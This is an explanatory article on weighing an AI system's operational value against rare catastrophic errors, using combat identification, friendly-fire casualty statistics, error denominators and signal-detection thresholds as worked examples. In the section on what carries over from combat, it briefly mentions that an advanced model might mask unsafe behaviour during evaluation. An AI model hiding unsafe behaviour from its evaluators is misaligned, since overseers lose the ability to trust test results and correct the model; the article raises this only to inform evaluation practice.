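# When rare catastrophic errors outweigh an AI system's operational value

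## The decision and the ideas it needs

Some automated systems work correctly nearly every time but, on rare occasions, do something disastrous. For example, an air-defence computer can classify thousands of aircraft correctly and then label a friendly jet as an incoming missile. Someone has to decide whether to approve such a system, usually before any disaster has happened, by weighing its operational value against the risk of a catastrophic error. Operational value is what the system adds to the outcome people want, compared with doing the task without it. A catastrophic error is a wrong action so harmful that it can cancel the gains from many correct ones.

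Much of the evidence on how to decide comes from combat identification, which means classifying a detected object as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown before using force. Armed forces have automated parts of this task since the Second World War, and they still make mistakes. *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that a US pilot ejected on 4 December 2026 after "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March, apparently under fire from Kuwaiti air defences. All seven aviators survived. Fire that hits a force's own or allied people or equipment is usually called friendly fire, and military sources also call it fratricide.

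### Why average accuracy cannot settle it

Suppose two systems each classify 10,000 aircraft and get 9,990 right. System A's ten errors are enemy surveillance drones that it labels unknown, so an operator takes another look. System B's ten errors are friendly jets that it labels hostile and fires on. Both systems are 99.9 percent accurate, but that figure doesn't help anyone choose between them, because accuracy gives every error the same weight and the systems differ only in the errors they make.

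The same problem arises in tests of software agents, which are language models that act through tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mean success rate counts a harmless formatting mistake and a deleted file equally. The paper deliberately leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because high scores on other measures would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent. It instead treats any worsening in safety as a violation of a hard constraint. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues on statistical grounds that when losses have a long tail (mostly small, occasionally enormous), the mean does not summarise what matters.

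A sensible cost-benefit calculation corrects the average by weighting each error by its harm. But the result depends on how often the disaster happens and how bad it is, and ordinary testing measures both poorly.

### Four outcomes, a base rate and a baseline

A system that must either treat an object as hostile or leave it alone can end up in one of four places.

| The object is | Treated as hostile | Left alone |
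|---|---|---|
| Hostile | **Hit:** a ship fires on an incoming cruise missile | **Miss:** an attacking drone flies on towards the carrier |
| Friendly or neutral | **False alarm:** a battery fires on an allied jet coming home | **Correct rejection:** a crew watches an airliner pass and holds fire |

A hit in this sense is a correct call, whether or not the weapon then strikes anything. Friendly fire from mistaken identity is a false alarm. So is shooting down an airliner, although no military would classify that as friendly fire. A miss can also be catastrophic, for example if a missile gets through an aircraft carrier's defences.

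The expected number of each outcome depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all encountered objects that are hostile. This share was extremely low in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kelsey Atherton, in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, cites a Pentagon advisory panel's count for the first 30 days of combat: nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot air-defence batteries might have had to counter, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. If every sortie passed one battery once, and the batteries wrongly labelled one friendly aircraft in a thousand as hostile, they would produce 41 false alarms. Even if they also caught all nine attacks, more than four in five of their "hostile" labels would be wrong. A system that labelled everything friendly would be right 99.98 percent of the time but would miss all nine attacks.

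The baseline is what would happen without the system: people alone, an older machine, or no action. For a missile-defence computer, it might be a crew reading the radar screen themselves, more slowly. An error count means little without a baseline. If a system hits two friendly aircraft in a war, that is an improvement if crews working without it might have hit five, but not if they might have hit none.

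Advocates of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for AI-assisted targeting, say it reduces harm and makes targeting more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for either claim. A rise in deaths after a system is introduced does not by itself show that the system caused it, since the pace and kind of fighting can change over the same years. Still, the promised improvement can't count as operational value until someone has measured it.

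The baseline also determines how reliable a system has to be. Human eyes and common sense already prevent most potential friendly fire, according to *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. The study judged 90 percent reliability adequate for a new identification device that adds one last check to those safeguards, but 90 percent would be disastrous if the same device replaced them.

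### How combat identification works

Combat identification combines general knowledge of the battle with specific information about the object on the screen. The general knowledge includes where friendly units should be and which direction an attack would probably come from. The military calls the specific information identification friend or foe, or IFF. IFF equipment is either cooperative or non-cooperative.

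In cooperative identification, the shooter's interrogator transmits a coded query, and a transponder on the target, if it holds the right key, sends back a coded reply that marks the target as a friend. Both messages need encryption. Without it, an enemy could counterfeit the reply and fly through the defences, or counterfeit the query and trick friendly aircraft into revealing their positions. An enemy could also record a genuine query and replay it, so the keys have to change often. Some US Army air-defence units in Europe complained that handling the keys was so onerous that it stifled their training. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, described the newer military standard, Mode 5, as giving positive and secure identification of friendly platforms that carry a transponder. It cannot identify enemies, or friends without the equipment.

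Non-cooperative sensors identify a target without its help by comparing what it reflects or gives off (a radar echo, a radio frequency, the sound of a tank) with stored signatures. They can positively identify an enemy, which question-and-answer equipment cannot do, but they need an enormous reference library. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a system for recognising aircraft by radar return would need data on dozens of types, each with several weapon loads, from every possible angle. Even a perfect match shows only what the object is, and not always which side it belongs to. In the 1991 Gulf War, Syrian allies had the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqi enemy, and Iraq had the same French-made aircraft as the French. Telling them apart takes subtler clues, such as a different engine or radar frequency.

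When a target does not answer a cooperative query, its identity remains unknown. It may be an enemy, a neutral, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

The fault can even lie with the shooter. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s in the Red Sea, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. The ship's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were tagged "unknown" rather than "friendly", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's own identification friend or foe (IFF) system was not working and that the people on watch did not know it. They mistook the jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni force then attacking the fleet.

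Rules of engagement determine whether to fire on a target classed as "unknown", and they differ with the consequences of a mistake. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the US Navy assumed during hostilities that an aircraft approaching a carrier was hostile unless it could prove itself friendly or at least unthreatening, because a single attacker might cripple the ship. Fighters defending a wide area of NATO territory treated an unknown aircraft as possibly friendly until they had positive evidence against it, because an intruder they let pass would meet another layer of defence. Tank crews take an approach closer to the Navy's, since the tank that shoots first usually survives. The exact threshold for firing can be calculated with a formula.

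### Where machine learning comes in

Machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort inputs into categories, are mostly used for non-cooperative identification. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a test flight in which a model aboard an F-35 sorted out ambiguous emitters and put its own combat identification on the pilot's display, which the company called a first for a tactical AI model in flight. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) explains that "emitters" here usually means radars and radios. After the flight, engineers retrained the model on new emitters within minutes, in time for the next one. Lockheed paid for the work itself and released few details. It claims faster decisions but gives no error rate, so outsiders can't fill in the false-alarm cell of the table.

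Classifiers are also used earlier in the chain, to spot possible targets. In the Maven Smart System, software that grew out of Project Maven, computer-vision models find and label potential targets in live satellite or drone video. Each appears in a yellow box, and a user can select one and compare ways to strike it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The user still makes the choice, but does so using video that a classifier has already labelled.

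Benchmark scores can overstate how far such labels can be trusted. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested networks that name vehicles in radar images. On the standard benchmark, which has ten types of military vehicle, a modern network scored 99.1 percent. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested the network on what was left. It still scored 73.3 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing, so much of the original score could be reached from the surrounding ground alone. On a newer benchmark with 40 types of civilian vehicle, accuracy was 96.8 percent on scenes like those in training and 22.8 percent on new ones.

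In another experiment, Shaya trained a network on images from two viewing angles but left out ten of the 40 vehicle types at the second angle, as if the reference library had a gap there. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network correctly named the missing types in 9 percent of tests at the second angle. It assigned 89.5 percent of their images to types it had seen at that angle. A transponder that fails to answer leaves a vehicle unidentified, but these networks could not answer "unknown" and usually named another vehicle type instead. Shaya describes the results as confident misidentifications, although the experiment counted labels, not confidence scores. These were also research networks, and a fielded system could have a rule for sending doubtful cases to an analyst. Shaya recommends such a rule, based on how far the viewing angle is from the nearest library entry.

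### What carries over from combat, and what doesn't

Combat identification is a good field for studying the decision, partly because people in it investigate their mistakes. The Navy's inquiry into the Gettysburg ran to 152 pages, and later work traced the IFF software fault to other ships across the fleet. Few commercial users of AI publish comparable investigations. The field also has a long history with automation. Question-and-answer IFF dates from the Second World War, and the Patriot's development dates from the 1960s.

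More important, soldiers die both when crews fire on their own side and when they hesitate to fire on the enemy. Friendly fire caused 24 percent of US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, yet the Office of Technology Assessment warned against trying to eliminate it. As precautions tighten, losses to friendly fire fall, but losses to the enemy rise because crews hesitate. Total losses are lowest at some intermediate level of precaution. Any proposal to make a system safer by making it more reluctant to act has to account for this tradeoff, and the harm from reluctance is unusually hard to ignore in combat.

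Some features of war do not carry over as well to other settings. An adversary may learn which characteristics a combat system's sensors rely on and alter them, so an error rate from peacetime trials can go out of date in a way that a rate for reading X-rays would not. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* suggests that this difference may be smaller for advanced AI, because a model might mask unsafe behaviour during evaluation. Combat also leaves little time to decide. The Gettysburg launched both missiles within about a minute, whereas a bank or a hospital can often hold a doubtful case until morning. Secrecy also limits the available record. The Navy withheld the names of those responsible and any punishments, and governments hesitate to share signature libraries even with allies because the libraries are so sensitive.

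The decision follows an order because most steps need a result from an earlier one. Whoever must approve or refuse a system first counts the errors and chooses what to divide them by. They then set the threshold, the strength of evidence above which the system acts. Once that is fixed, they can add up benefit and harm against the baseline. The sum usually depends on how often the rare error happens, which needs a separate estimate. The next step is to test whether a human reviewer would catch the error in time. Finally, they judge how much extra weight the worst outcomes deserve, and either approve the system, with limits and grounds for withdrawal fixed in advance, or refuse it. The Patriot's record in 2003 can be used to try the whole sequence on a real system.

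## Count the errors and choose what to divide them by

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one. Both numbers can be badly wrong, as estimates of friendly fire show. For years, military writers attributed about 2 percent of casualties to friendly fire. When the Office of Technology Assessment looked at the few battles and wars with good records, it found figures between 10 and 24 percent.

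### Where the 2 percent came from

Sa'adah (1992), in *Friendly Fire*, traced the number to the French army of the First World War. A 1915 survey of hospitals behind the front found that French guns caused 2.2 percent of the artillery wounds. After the war, the French general Percin multiplied that percentage by all 3.3 million French artillery casualties and got roughly 75,000. He thought the percentage was "certainly far below reality", but used it because every side in the argument over the losses would accept it.

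A US Infantry School textbook repeated the figure of 75,000 but left out the doubts about it. In 1982 Charles Shrader, an Army officer who had collected incident reports from several wars, concluded that friendly fire caused "something less than 2 percent" of all casualties, and other writers relied on his estimate. Shrader later told a reporter that it "wasn't by any means scientifically derived".

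The hospital survey could not support such a broad claim because it covered only men with artillery wounds who had lived long enough to reach a rear hospital. It left out those who died earlier and the victims of friendly fire from rifles, machine guns and grenades.

### What the casualty surveys found

Casualty surveys had already produced better numbers. In a casualty survey, investigators examine all the dead and wounded from a defined fight and try to establish who fired in each case. James Hopkins, a battalion doctor, did this almost alone during the Second World War. He kept a diary of the casualties who reached the aid station on the Pacific island of New Georgia and later in Burma, then interviewed survivors in the rest camps. A team on Bougainville, another Pacific island, had three surgeons and a pathologist, who could use X-rays, autopsies and the metal from the wounds. In Vietnam,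 about 125 people worked on a survey over two years. They recorded which weapon had caused each wound, although friendly fire wasn't one of their research questions.

Sa'adah re-examined these surveys using a single definition, which required that the shooter meant to hit the enemy. The Office of Technology Assessment published the results alongside the official count for the 1991 Gulf War.

| Survey | Casualties examined | Friendly-fire share of deaths | Friendly-fire share of dead and wounded together |
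|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 | 13% | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,778 | 15% | 12% |
| Bougainville, autopsies only | 91 | 24% | – |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | not calculated | at least 11% |
| Vietnam, autopsies only | 500 | at least 10% | – |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 613 | 24% (35 of 146) | 17% |

Elsewhere the same study puts US deaths in the Gulf War at 148, which still makes the share 24 percent.

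Some rows are more reliable than others. The Bougainville pathologist examined about a quarter of the dead, depending on workload and the condition of the bodies, so the 15 percent from the full survey is probably a better guide than the 24 percent from the autopsies. The Vietnam figures are minimums because Sa'adah counted only casualties from four weapons that the enemy was very unlikely to have: the M16 rifle, the M79 grenade launcher, artillery and the Claymore mine. That leaves out mortars and ordinary grenades, which had caused about a third of the friendly-fire casualties in Hopkins's survey and a quarter of those on Bougainville.

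The percentage also depends on the definition used. Hopkins's own figure was 18 percent of all casualties, because it included men who had hurt themselves cleaning their weapons and a soldier who died when an ammunition case tore loose from its parachute. Under the narrower definition, the figure is 14 percent.

The Gulf War count still mixes different kinds of incidents. The Pentagon's list includes a missile that malfunctioned in flight and killed seven Marines, and an artillery round that burst early and killed a soldier. A better way of telling friend from enemy probably wouldn't have saved any of the eight. Without their deaths, the friendly-fire share falls from 24 percent to about 18 percent. The list also includes three damaged tanks that US crews deliberately destroyed to keep the enemy from using them.

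### Errors that leave no trace

A shell fragment rarely shows who fired the shell, and investigators have sometimes known for certain only because the ammunition happened to leave a mark. After night fighting off Guadalcanal in the Second World War, the crew of the US cruiser Atlanta found 19 hits from shells containing green dye. American warships carried a few dyed shells, each ship with its own colour, so that gunners firing at the same target could tell their splashes apart, and green belonged to the San Francisco, another American cruiser. Without the dye, the Atlanta's crew might well have blamed the Japanese for all 19 hits. The depleted uranium in US tank rounds left a similar mark in 1991, and again the friendly-fire count was higher than people had suspected.

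Other cases were hard to find in the records because US casualty forms did not list friendly fire as a cause. In Vietnam it was recorded as "accidental self-destruction" or "misadventure". People also had reason to keep quiet, since a full account could end a career. In 1758 two British colonial detachments fired on each other in the fog, killing between 13 and 40 men. George Washington, who commanded one of them, left the circumstances out of the next day's reports and didn't write about the episode for almost 30 years.

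Sa'adah distinguishes surveys from incident reports. In a survey, investigators examine every casualty, and "friendly" and "enemy" are equally acceptable answers. Incident reports come from cases that already look suspicious, so they give only a minimum count of friendly fire. The 1991 count covers every casualty of the war but falls short of a survey because investigators did not ask the same open question about all 613 cases. The commanders who reported friendly fire also risked punishment from an inquiry. So the 24 percent could be too low, even though it is too high as a measure of mistaken identity.

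A machine classifier can have the same problem. It may log every label it assigns, but the log doesn't show which labels were wrong. If it labels a friendly drone hostile and a ship destroys the drone over open water, the wreck may never be examined, in which case the false alarm will be recorded as a correct identification.

### Why a share of casualties misleads

Every percentage in the table is friendly-fire casualties divided by total casualties. This is a reasonable measure of the share of an army's casualties caused by its own weapons, but it doesn't reliably show how often soldiers fire on their own side, because the total depends mostly on how many casualties the enemy inflicts.

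In 1991 friendly fire killed 35 Americans, and other battle causes killed about 113. If a stronger Iraqi army had killed ten times as many, the same 35 deaths would have been 3 percent of the total, even though American gunners would have made the same mistakes.

Mock battles give a real example of a low share. At the Army's National Training Center in California, visiting units fight a resident opposing force. The weapons fire coded laser pulses, and sensors on the vehicles register the hits. Goldsmith (1986), in *Applying the National Training Center Experience*, reviewed records of 83 battles and found 18 cases in which the visitors "killed" one of their own vehicles. That came to 1 to 3 percent of their vehicle losses. The range is wide because the computer often failed to match a kill with a shooter, and Goldsmith had to estimate how many it had missed.

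The Office of Technology Assessment suggests that this is so far below the Gulf War figure partly because the opposing force trains on the same ground all year and is very good. It destroys a lot of vehicles, which lowers the friendly-fire share. The instruments may also have missed some friendly fire, which is more likely in dusty conditions, because dust blocks the lasers but would not stop a real tank round.

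Comparisons between wars should also use figures that count the same kinds of casualties. A preliminary count for the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003 attributed about 11 percent of 115 US battle deaths to friendly fire, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* (2004). This should be compared with the 24 percent for 1991, which also covers only deaths. The 17 percent in the table is also from 1991, but it includes the wounded, so comparing it with the 11 percent would understate the improvement.

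The drop from 24 to 11 percent seems to reflect fewer friendly-fire deaths rather than a stronger enemy. Deaths from other battle causes were similar in the two wars (about 113 and 102), while friendly-fire deaths fell from 35 to about 13. But neither figure shows how many chances there were to make the mistake. The 2003 count also covers only American deaths, so it leaves out two British airmen who died when a US Patriot battery shot down their Tornado.

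### What the denominator does

The training centre's artillery records show how much an error rate can change when the number of errors stays the same. An artillery mission is a request for fire on a particular spot, usually one that the gunners can't see. Goldsmith had logs of 116 battles, averaging 26.7 missions each. About 33 percent of missions landed on the enemy or close enough to suppress it, 3.6 percent struck friendly forces (the study's abstract gives 3.1 percent), and the rest did nothing useful.

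| Denominator | Rate of hitting friends | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| All missions | 3.6% | How risky is the next call for fire? |
| Missions that hit either side | about 10% | When artillery hits someone, how often is it the wrong side? |
| Battles | about one mission per battle | How many such accidents should a commander expect? |
| Battles, counting each at most once | 44% (51 of 116) | How likely is a battle to pass without one? |

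A unit could halve the first figure without making its own troops any safer by firing twice as many missions and aiming the extra ones at empty desert. Those extra missions would not change the second figure, but it would drop from about 10 percent to about 5 if the gunners hit the enemy twice as often and hit friendly troops just as often as before.

In a real war the second figure is also very hard to obtain. An Army newsletter proposed dividing friendly-fire casualties by all the casualties US forces had inflicted on both sides. Sa'adah rejected this because nobody can count the enemy's casualties completely, and called such denominators "machines for the perpetual generation of dishonest reports". This objection is strong for an infantry battle but weaker for a missile battery, which fires rarely and can log each launch.

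For an identification system, the most useful denominator is usually the number of friendly or neutral objects it examines. Dividing by that number gives the false-alarm rate, the share of those objects that the system treats as hostile. Unlike a share of casualties, this rate doesn't change just because the enemy sends more attackers.

Someone still has to decide what counts as one examination. An aircraft that flies past four batteries could count once or four times, and a radar may reassess it many times on each pass. One false alarm per thousand aircraft is very different from one per thousand radar updates. Counting the errors requires a similar choice. In one of the mock battles, a tank fired 12 times in two minutes at a friendly tank that was withdrawing towards it, and finally "killed" it. An evaluator could count that as 12 wrong shots, one wrong kill, or one mistaken belief that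 lasted two minutes.

A single average can also hide the conditions in which errors are most common. Of the 18 friendly vehicle kills that Goldsmith found, eight happened in 11 night attacks and ten in the other 72 battles. Night attacks therefore had about five times as many friendly vehicle kills per battle, although the sample is small and two nights account for six of the eight. A system tested mostly in daylight could have an accurate overall error rate that is no use for predicting its errors at night.

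### How much of the harm is misidentification

Sorting the errors by cause gives some idea of how many an identification system could prevent. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces an Army breakdown of 58 direct-fire incidents (those in which the shooter aims at the target itself) from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. Misidentification was the main cause in 26 percent, poor coordination in 45 percent and inexperience in 19 percent. The rest were unexplained.

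The training data support the same conclusion. Goldsmith judged that only three of the 18 vehicle kills would have required an electronic friend-or-foe device to prevent. In nine cases, the shooter would only have needed to know where neighbouring units were, and in the other six, where individual friendly vehicles were.

So even a perfect classifier would remove only part of the harm, though that part could be much larger than a quarter, because these breakdowns list only one main cause from a chain of mistakes. A lost tank crew that fires on its own side has also failed to recognise its target, and a reliable warning might stop the shot. Goldsmith accepted that an identification device could also have worked in the nine cases of mistaken units, but thought better information about positions would be enough.

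No classifier could prevent the disasters that happen because nobody is looking at the target. On 25 July 1944, near Saint-Lô in Normandy, waves of American heavy bombers aimed at the dust and smoke from earlier bombs, which the wind was blowing towards American lines. That morning they killed 111 of their own side, three times the friendly-fire deaths of the whole Gulf War, and wounded 490. The Army's 58 incidents include nothing of this kind, and counting incidents gives a mistake that kills one soldier the same weight as a mistake that kills many.

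A system's scope also limits its benefit. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a Defense Department analysis of training and combat from 1990 to 1999, in which ground forces were the victims in about 97 percent of friendly-fire cases. A flawless aircraft classifier would have prevented very few of those cases. It might still be well worth having, since one aircraft can carry a large crew or a few hundred passengers.

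### The record since 2024

There is still no settled way to count errors. One night in December 2024, the USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at friendly jets and shot down one, a Navy F/A-18. According to Air Force Times, the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. The error count for that night could be three aircraft targeted, two missiles fired, one jet lost or zero deaths.

The cause is just as hard to classify, and analysts could reasonably disagree over whether to file it under misidentification or coordination. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that investigators called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Gettysburg had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that night's strikes. The watch was changing,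 a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft had a fault. The article says no mechanical failure contributed, yet it lists that fault and the failure of the ship's identification system among the reasons the jets appeared as "unknown". Air Force Times adds that the data link between ships and aircraft had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening.

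Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* relays press reports, based on preliminary assessments, that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles and brought down all three jets in March 2026. The losses at first appeared to be the work of Kuwaiti air defences, which could have meant ground-based missile batteries. If the reports are right, the three losses may come from one mistaken belief, and counting them as three independent failures would distort any estimate of how often such errors happen.

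The F-16 that went down on 4 December 2026 may not fit the usual definition of friendly fire. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) calls it a confirmed case, but Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, notes that it's unclear whether anything hit the jet before the pilot ejected. Counting only hits might therefore exclude this case, while counting wrong decisions to target would include it. The military's explanation is preliminary, and its investigation continues.

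None of these accounts attributes any of the losses to an AI system, and they don't give enough information to calculate an error rate. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, but those attacks were opportunities to miss a real threat. Calculating a false-alarm rate requires the number of friendly flights within range of Navy ships, which the article doesn't give.

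### Settling the count before the trials

It is best to fix the counting rules before testing begins, while nobody knows which version would make the system look good.

1. Define the error as a wrong decision, such as treating a friendly or neutral aircraft as hostile. Record launches, hits and deaths separately, so that a missile that narrowly misses a friendly jet still appears in the figures. Mechanical failures that better identification couldn't prevent belong in a separate list.
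2. Choose a unit of exposure that people can count completely, for example one friendly aircraft passing through a battery's range, with a rule for when a second pass counts again. Split the count by the conditions that matter, such as day and night. Publish the raw numbers along with the rate, since other people may need a different denominator.
3. Decide who will establish what each object really was. Investigators should check every case or a random sample, including the apparent successes, and ask the same questions each time. If they can't tell, the answer is "unknown", and it should not slide into the "enemy" column by default. The operators should report what they saw, but they shouldn't have the final word on an error that could cost them their jobs.
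4. Group errors that share a cause, and report the number of separate incidents as well as the total. Three aircraft lost to one pilot's mistake are three losses but only one incident.

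## Set the threshold for acting

The errors an identification system makes depend partly on how strong its operators require the evidence to be before it acts. Requiring stronger evidence nearly always reduces false alarms, but the system then misses more hostile objects. Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar work in the 1940s and 1950s, describes this tradeoff and provides a formula for the best threshold.

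### Two overlapping bell curves

Suppose a system combines all its data on a contact (a detected object), such as speed, heading and radar return, into a single score for how hostile the contact looks. Hostile contacts usually score higher than friendly ones, but not always, because weather, viewing angle and electrical noise also affect the score. On a chart, the scores of many friendly contacts form a bell curve, and those of hostile contacts form a second bell curve further to the right.

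In the standard version of the theory, both curves have the same width, and distances are measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The friendly curve is centred at zero and the hostile curve at d′ ("d-prime"), the system's sensitivity. The curves coincide when d′ is 0, which makes the score useless, and overlap only a little when d′ is 3.

The threshold is a vertical line across both curves, and the system treats every contact to the right of it as hostile. The hit rate is the share of the area under the hostile curve that lies to the right of the line, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for the friendly curve. Moving the line to the right lowers both rates but doesn't change d′, which depends on the sensor and the conditions.

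Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* shows how to calculate d′, the distance between the centres of the signal and no-signal curves, from test results. In one example, an observer reports a signal in 47 of the 60 trials that contain one and in 21 of the 60 that don't. The hit rate of 78 percent means the threshold is 0.78 standard deviations below the centre of the signal curve. The false-alarm rate of 35 percent means it is 0.39 standard deviations above the centre of the no-signal curve. Adding the two distances gives a d′ of about 1.17.

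Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the system never fires, to the top right, where it always fires. A higher d′ bends the curve towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero.

The same sensor, with d′ = 3, can have a hit rate of 93 percent and a false-alarm rate of 6.7 percent at one threshold, and a hit rate of 40 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent at another. A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Yet *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) reports that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified only a high hit rate. The US aviation regulator once ordered airlines to shut down their collision-warning devices because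 the alarms were distracting pilots and controllers.

### The formula for the best threshold

Finding the best threshold starts with the contacts whose scores are close to some value x. If F and H are the total numbers of friendly and hostile contacts, and f(x) and h(x) are the heights of their bell curves at x, then the ratio of friendly to hostile contacts in this group is F × f(x) to H × h(x).

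If the system fires at the whole group, it pays the cost of a false alarm for each friend. If it holds fire, it pays the cost of a miss for each hostile. Correct outcomes count as zero for now. Firing is the better choice when

H × h(x) × cost of a miss > F × f(x) × cost of a false alarm

which rearranges to

h(x) ÷ f(x) > (F ÷ H) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely a hostile contact is than a friendly one to produce that score. The right side, usually written β, is the number of friends per hostile multiplied by the number of misses that are as bad as one false alarm. Swets and colleagues credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954.

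Correct outcomes can have values too. The general form uses all four:

β = (F ÷ H) × (value of a correct rejection − value of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit − value of a miss)

The ratio depends only on the differences between the outcomes' values. Suppose a miss loses 1 unit, a false alarm loses 20, and a hit gains 1 because it also discourages further attacks. The denominator, the difference between a hit and a miss, is then 2, and the ratio falls from 20 to 10. Losses are negative numbers in this version, but Swets and colleagues write costs as positive numbers and add them to the benefits, so it is easy to get a sign wrong when combining the two.

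For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at score x works out to e raised to the power (d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the position of the best threshold:

x* = d′/2 + ln β ÷ d′

The first term is the midpoint between the two centres, where the curves cross and the likelihood ratio is 1. The second term moves the threshold to the right when friends outnumber hostiles or false alarms do more harm than misses, and to the left in the opposite cases.

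### An example with 1,100 contacts

A battery meets 1,000 friendly and 100 hostile contacts. Its sensitivity is 3, and its owners judge one false alarm to be as bad as 20 misses. The system fires whenever it labels a contact hostile, and for simplicity we assume it always hits what it fires at.

There are ten friends per hostile and the cost ratio is 20, so β is 10 × 20 = 200. The best threshold is 1.5 + ln 200 ÷ 3, or about 3.27. The base rate raises it 0.77 above the midpoint of 1.5, and the cost ratio raises it another 1.00. The table compares the cost of this threshold with that of some alternatives, using unrounded figures and counting each miss as one unit.

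| Threshold | β | Friends shot | Hostiles stopped | Hostiles missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 (neutral) | 1 | 67 | 93 | 7 | 1,343 |
| 2.27 (fewest errors) | 10 | 12 | 77 | 23 | 257 |
| 3.27 (lowest cost) | 200 | 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 71 |
| 4.27 | 4,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Never fire | – | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

At the neutral threshold, the system catches nearly every attacker but shoots two friends for every three enemies. Switching it off would be far better.

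The threshold in the second row is the most accurate, classifying about 97 percent of contacts correctly, compared with 94 percent for the lowest-harm threshold. But it results in more than three times as much harm, because the system shoots about 11 more friends. The lowest-harm threshold lets most of the attackers through, but it is still the best this sensor can do if a false alarm really is 20 times as bad as a miss.

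Setting the threshold one standard deviation too low raises the cost from 71 to 257, while setting it one standard deviation too high raises the cost only to 90. In a case like this, people who are unsure where to set the threshold should choose the higher, stricter setting.

The cost ratio doesn't have to be very precise. When the true ratio is 20, the total cost rises from 71 to about 75 if the owners set the threshold for a ratio of 10, and to about 74 if they set it for a ratio of 40.

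The far end of the friendly curve is a bigger worry. Swets and colleagues put the values of β seen in practice between about one-fifth and 5, and this example calls for 200. Only about one friendly contact in 1,800 scores above the best threshold. A bell curve that fits the rest well may give a badly wrong rate for scores that high. Some false alarms in practice are also confident errors, which score too high for any practical threshold to stop.

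The same rule works for probabilities. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) explains that many machine-learning classifiers compare a score, such as a probability, with an adjustable threshold. With a cost ratio of 20, firing makes sense only if the contact is more than 20 times as likely to be hostile as friendly, which means a probability of hostility above about 95 percent. A cutoff of 50 percent would treat the two errors as equally bad. Google's *What-If Tool* for inspecting classifiers lets developers enter a cost ratio because the two errors are very rarely equally bad in practice.

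### What a better sensor buys

With the same contacts and the same cost ratio, the best achievable result depends heavily on d′.

| d′ | Best threshold | Friends shot | Hostiles stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.65 | 0.13 | 5 | 98 |
| 3 | 3.27 | 0.54 | 40 | 71 |
| 4 | 3.32 | 0.44 | 75 | 34 |
| 5 | 3.56 | 0.19 | 93 | 11 |

At d′ = 2 the system is almost worthless at any threshold. Even the best threshold is so strict that the system stops only five attackers, and the total cost is 98, compared with 100 if it never fires.

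A sensitivity (d′) of 2 isn't unusually bad, either. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022) lists published values for a range of tests, including 0.8 for eyewitness identification of faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 1.6 to 1.8 for cervical cancer tests, and 2.0 for a common prostate cancer blood test. Values of 3 or more are rare. The list dates from 2002 and includes no combat sensors or modern neural networks, some of which may do much better. Still, a buyer should ask for evidence before assuming a d′ of 3, especially under battlefield conditions.

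Surprisingly, the table shows that improving the sensor from 2 to 3 raises the number of friends shot from 0.13 to 0.54, even though the owners choose the best threshold each time. A system that can barely tell friend from enemy should hardly ever fire, while a better one should fire more often, and some of the extra shots will hit friends. The total cost still falls because the better system stops 35 more attackers.

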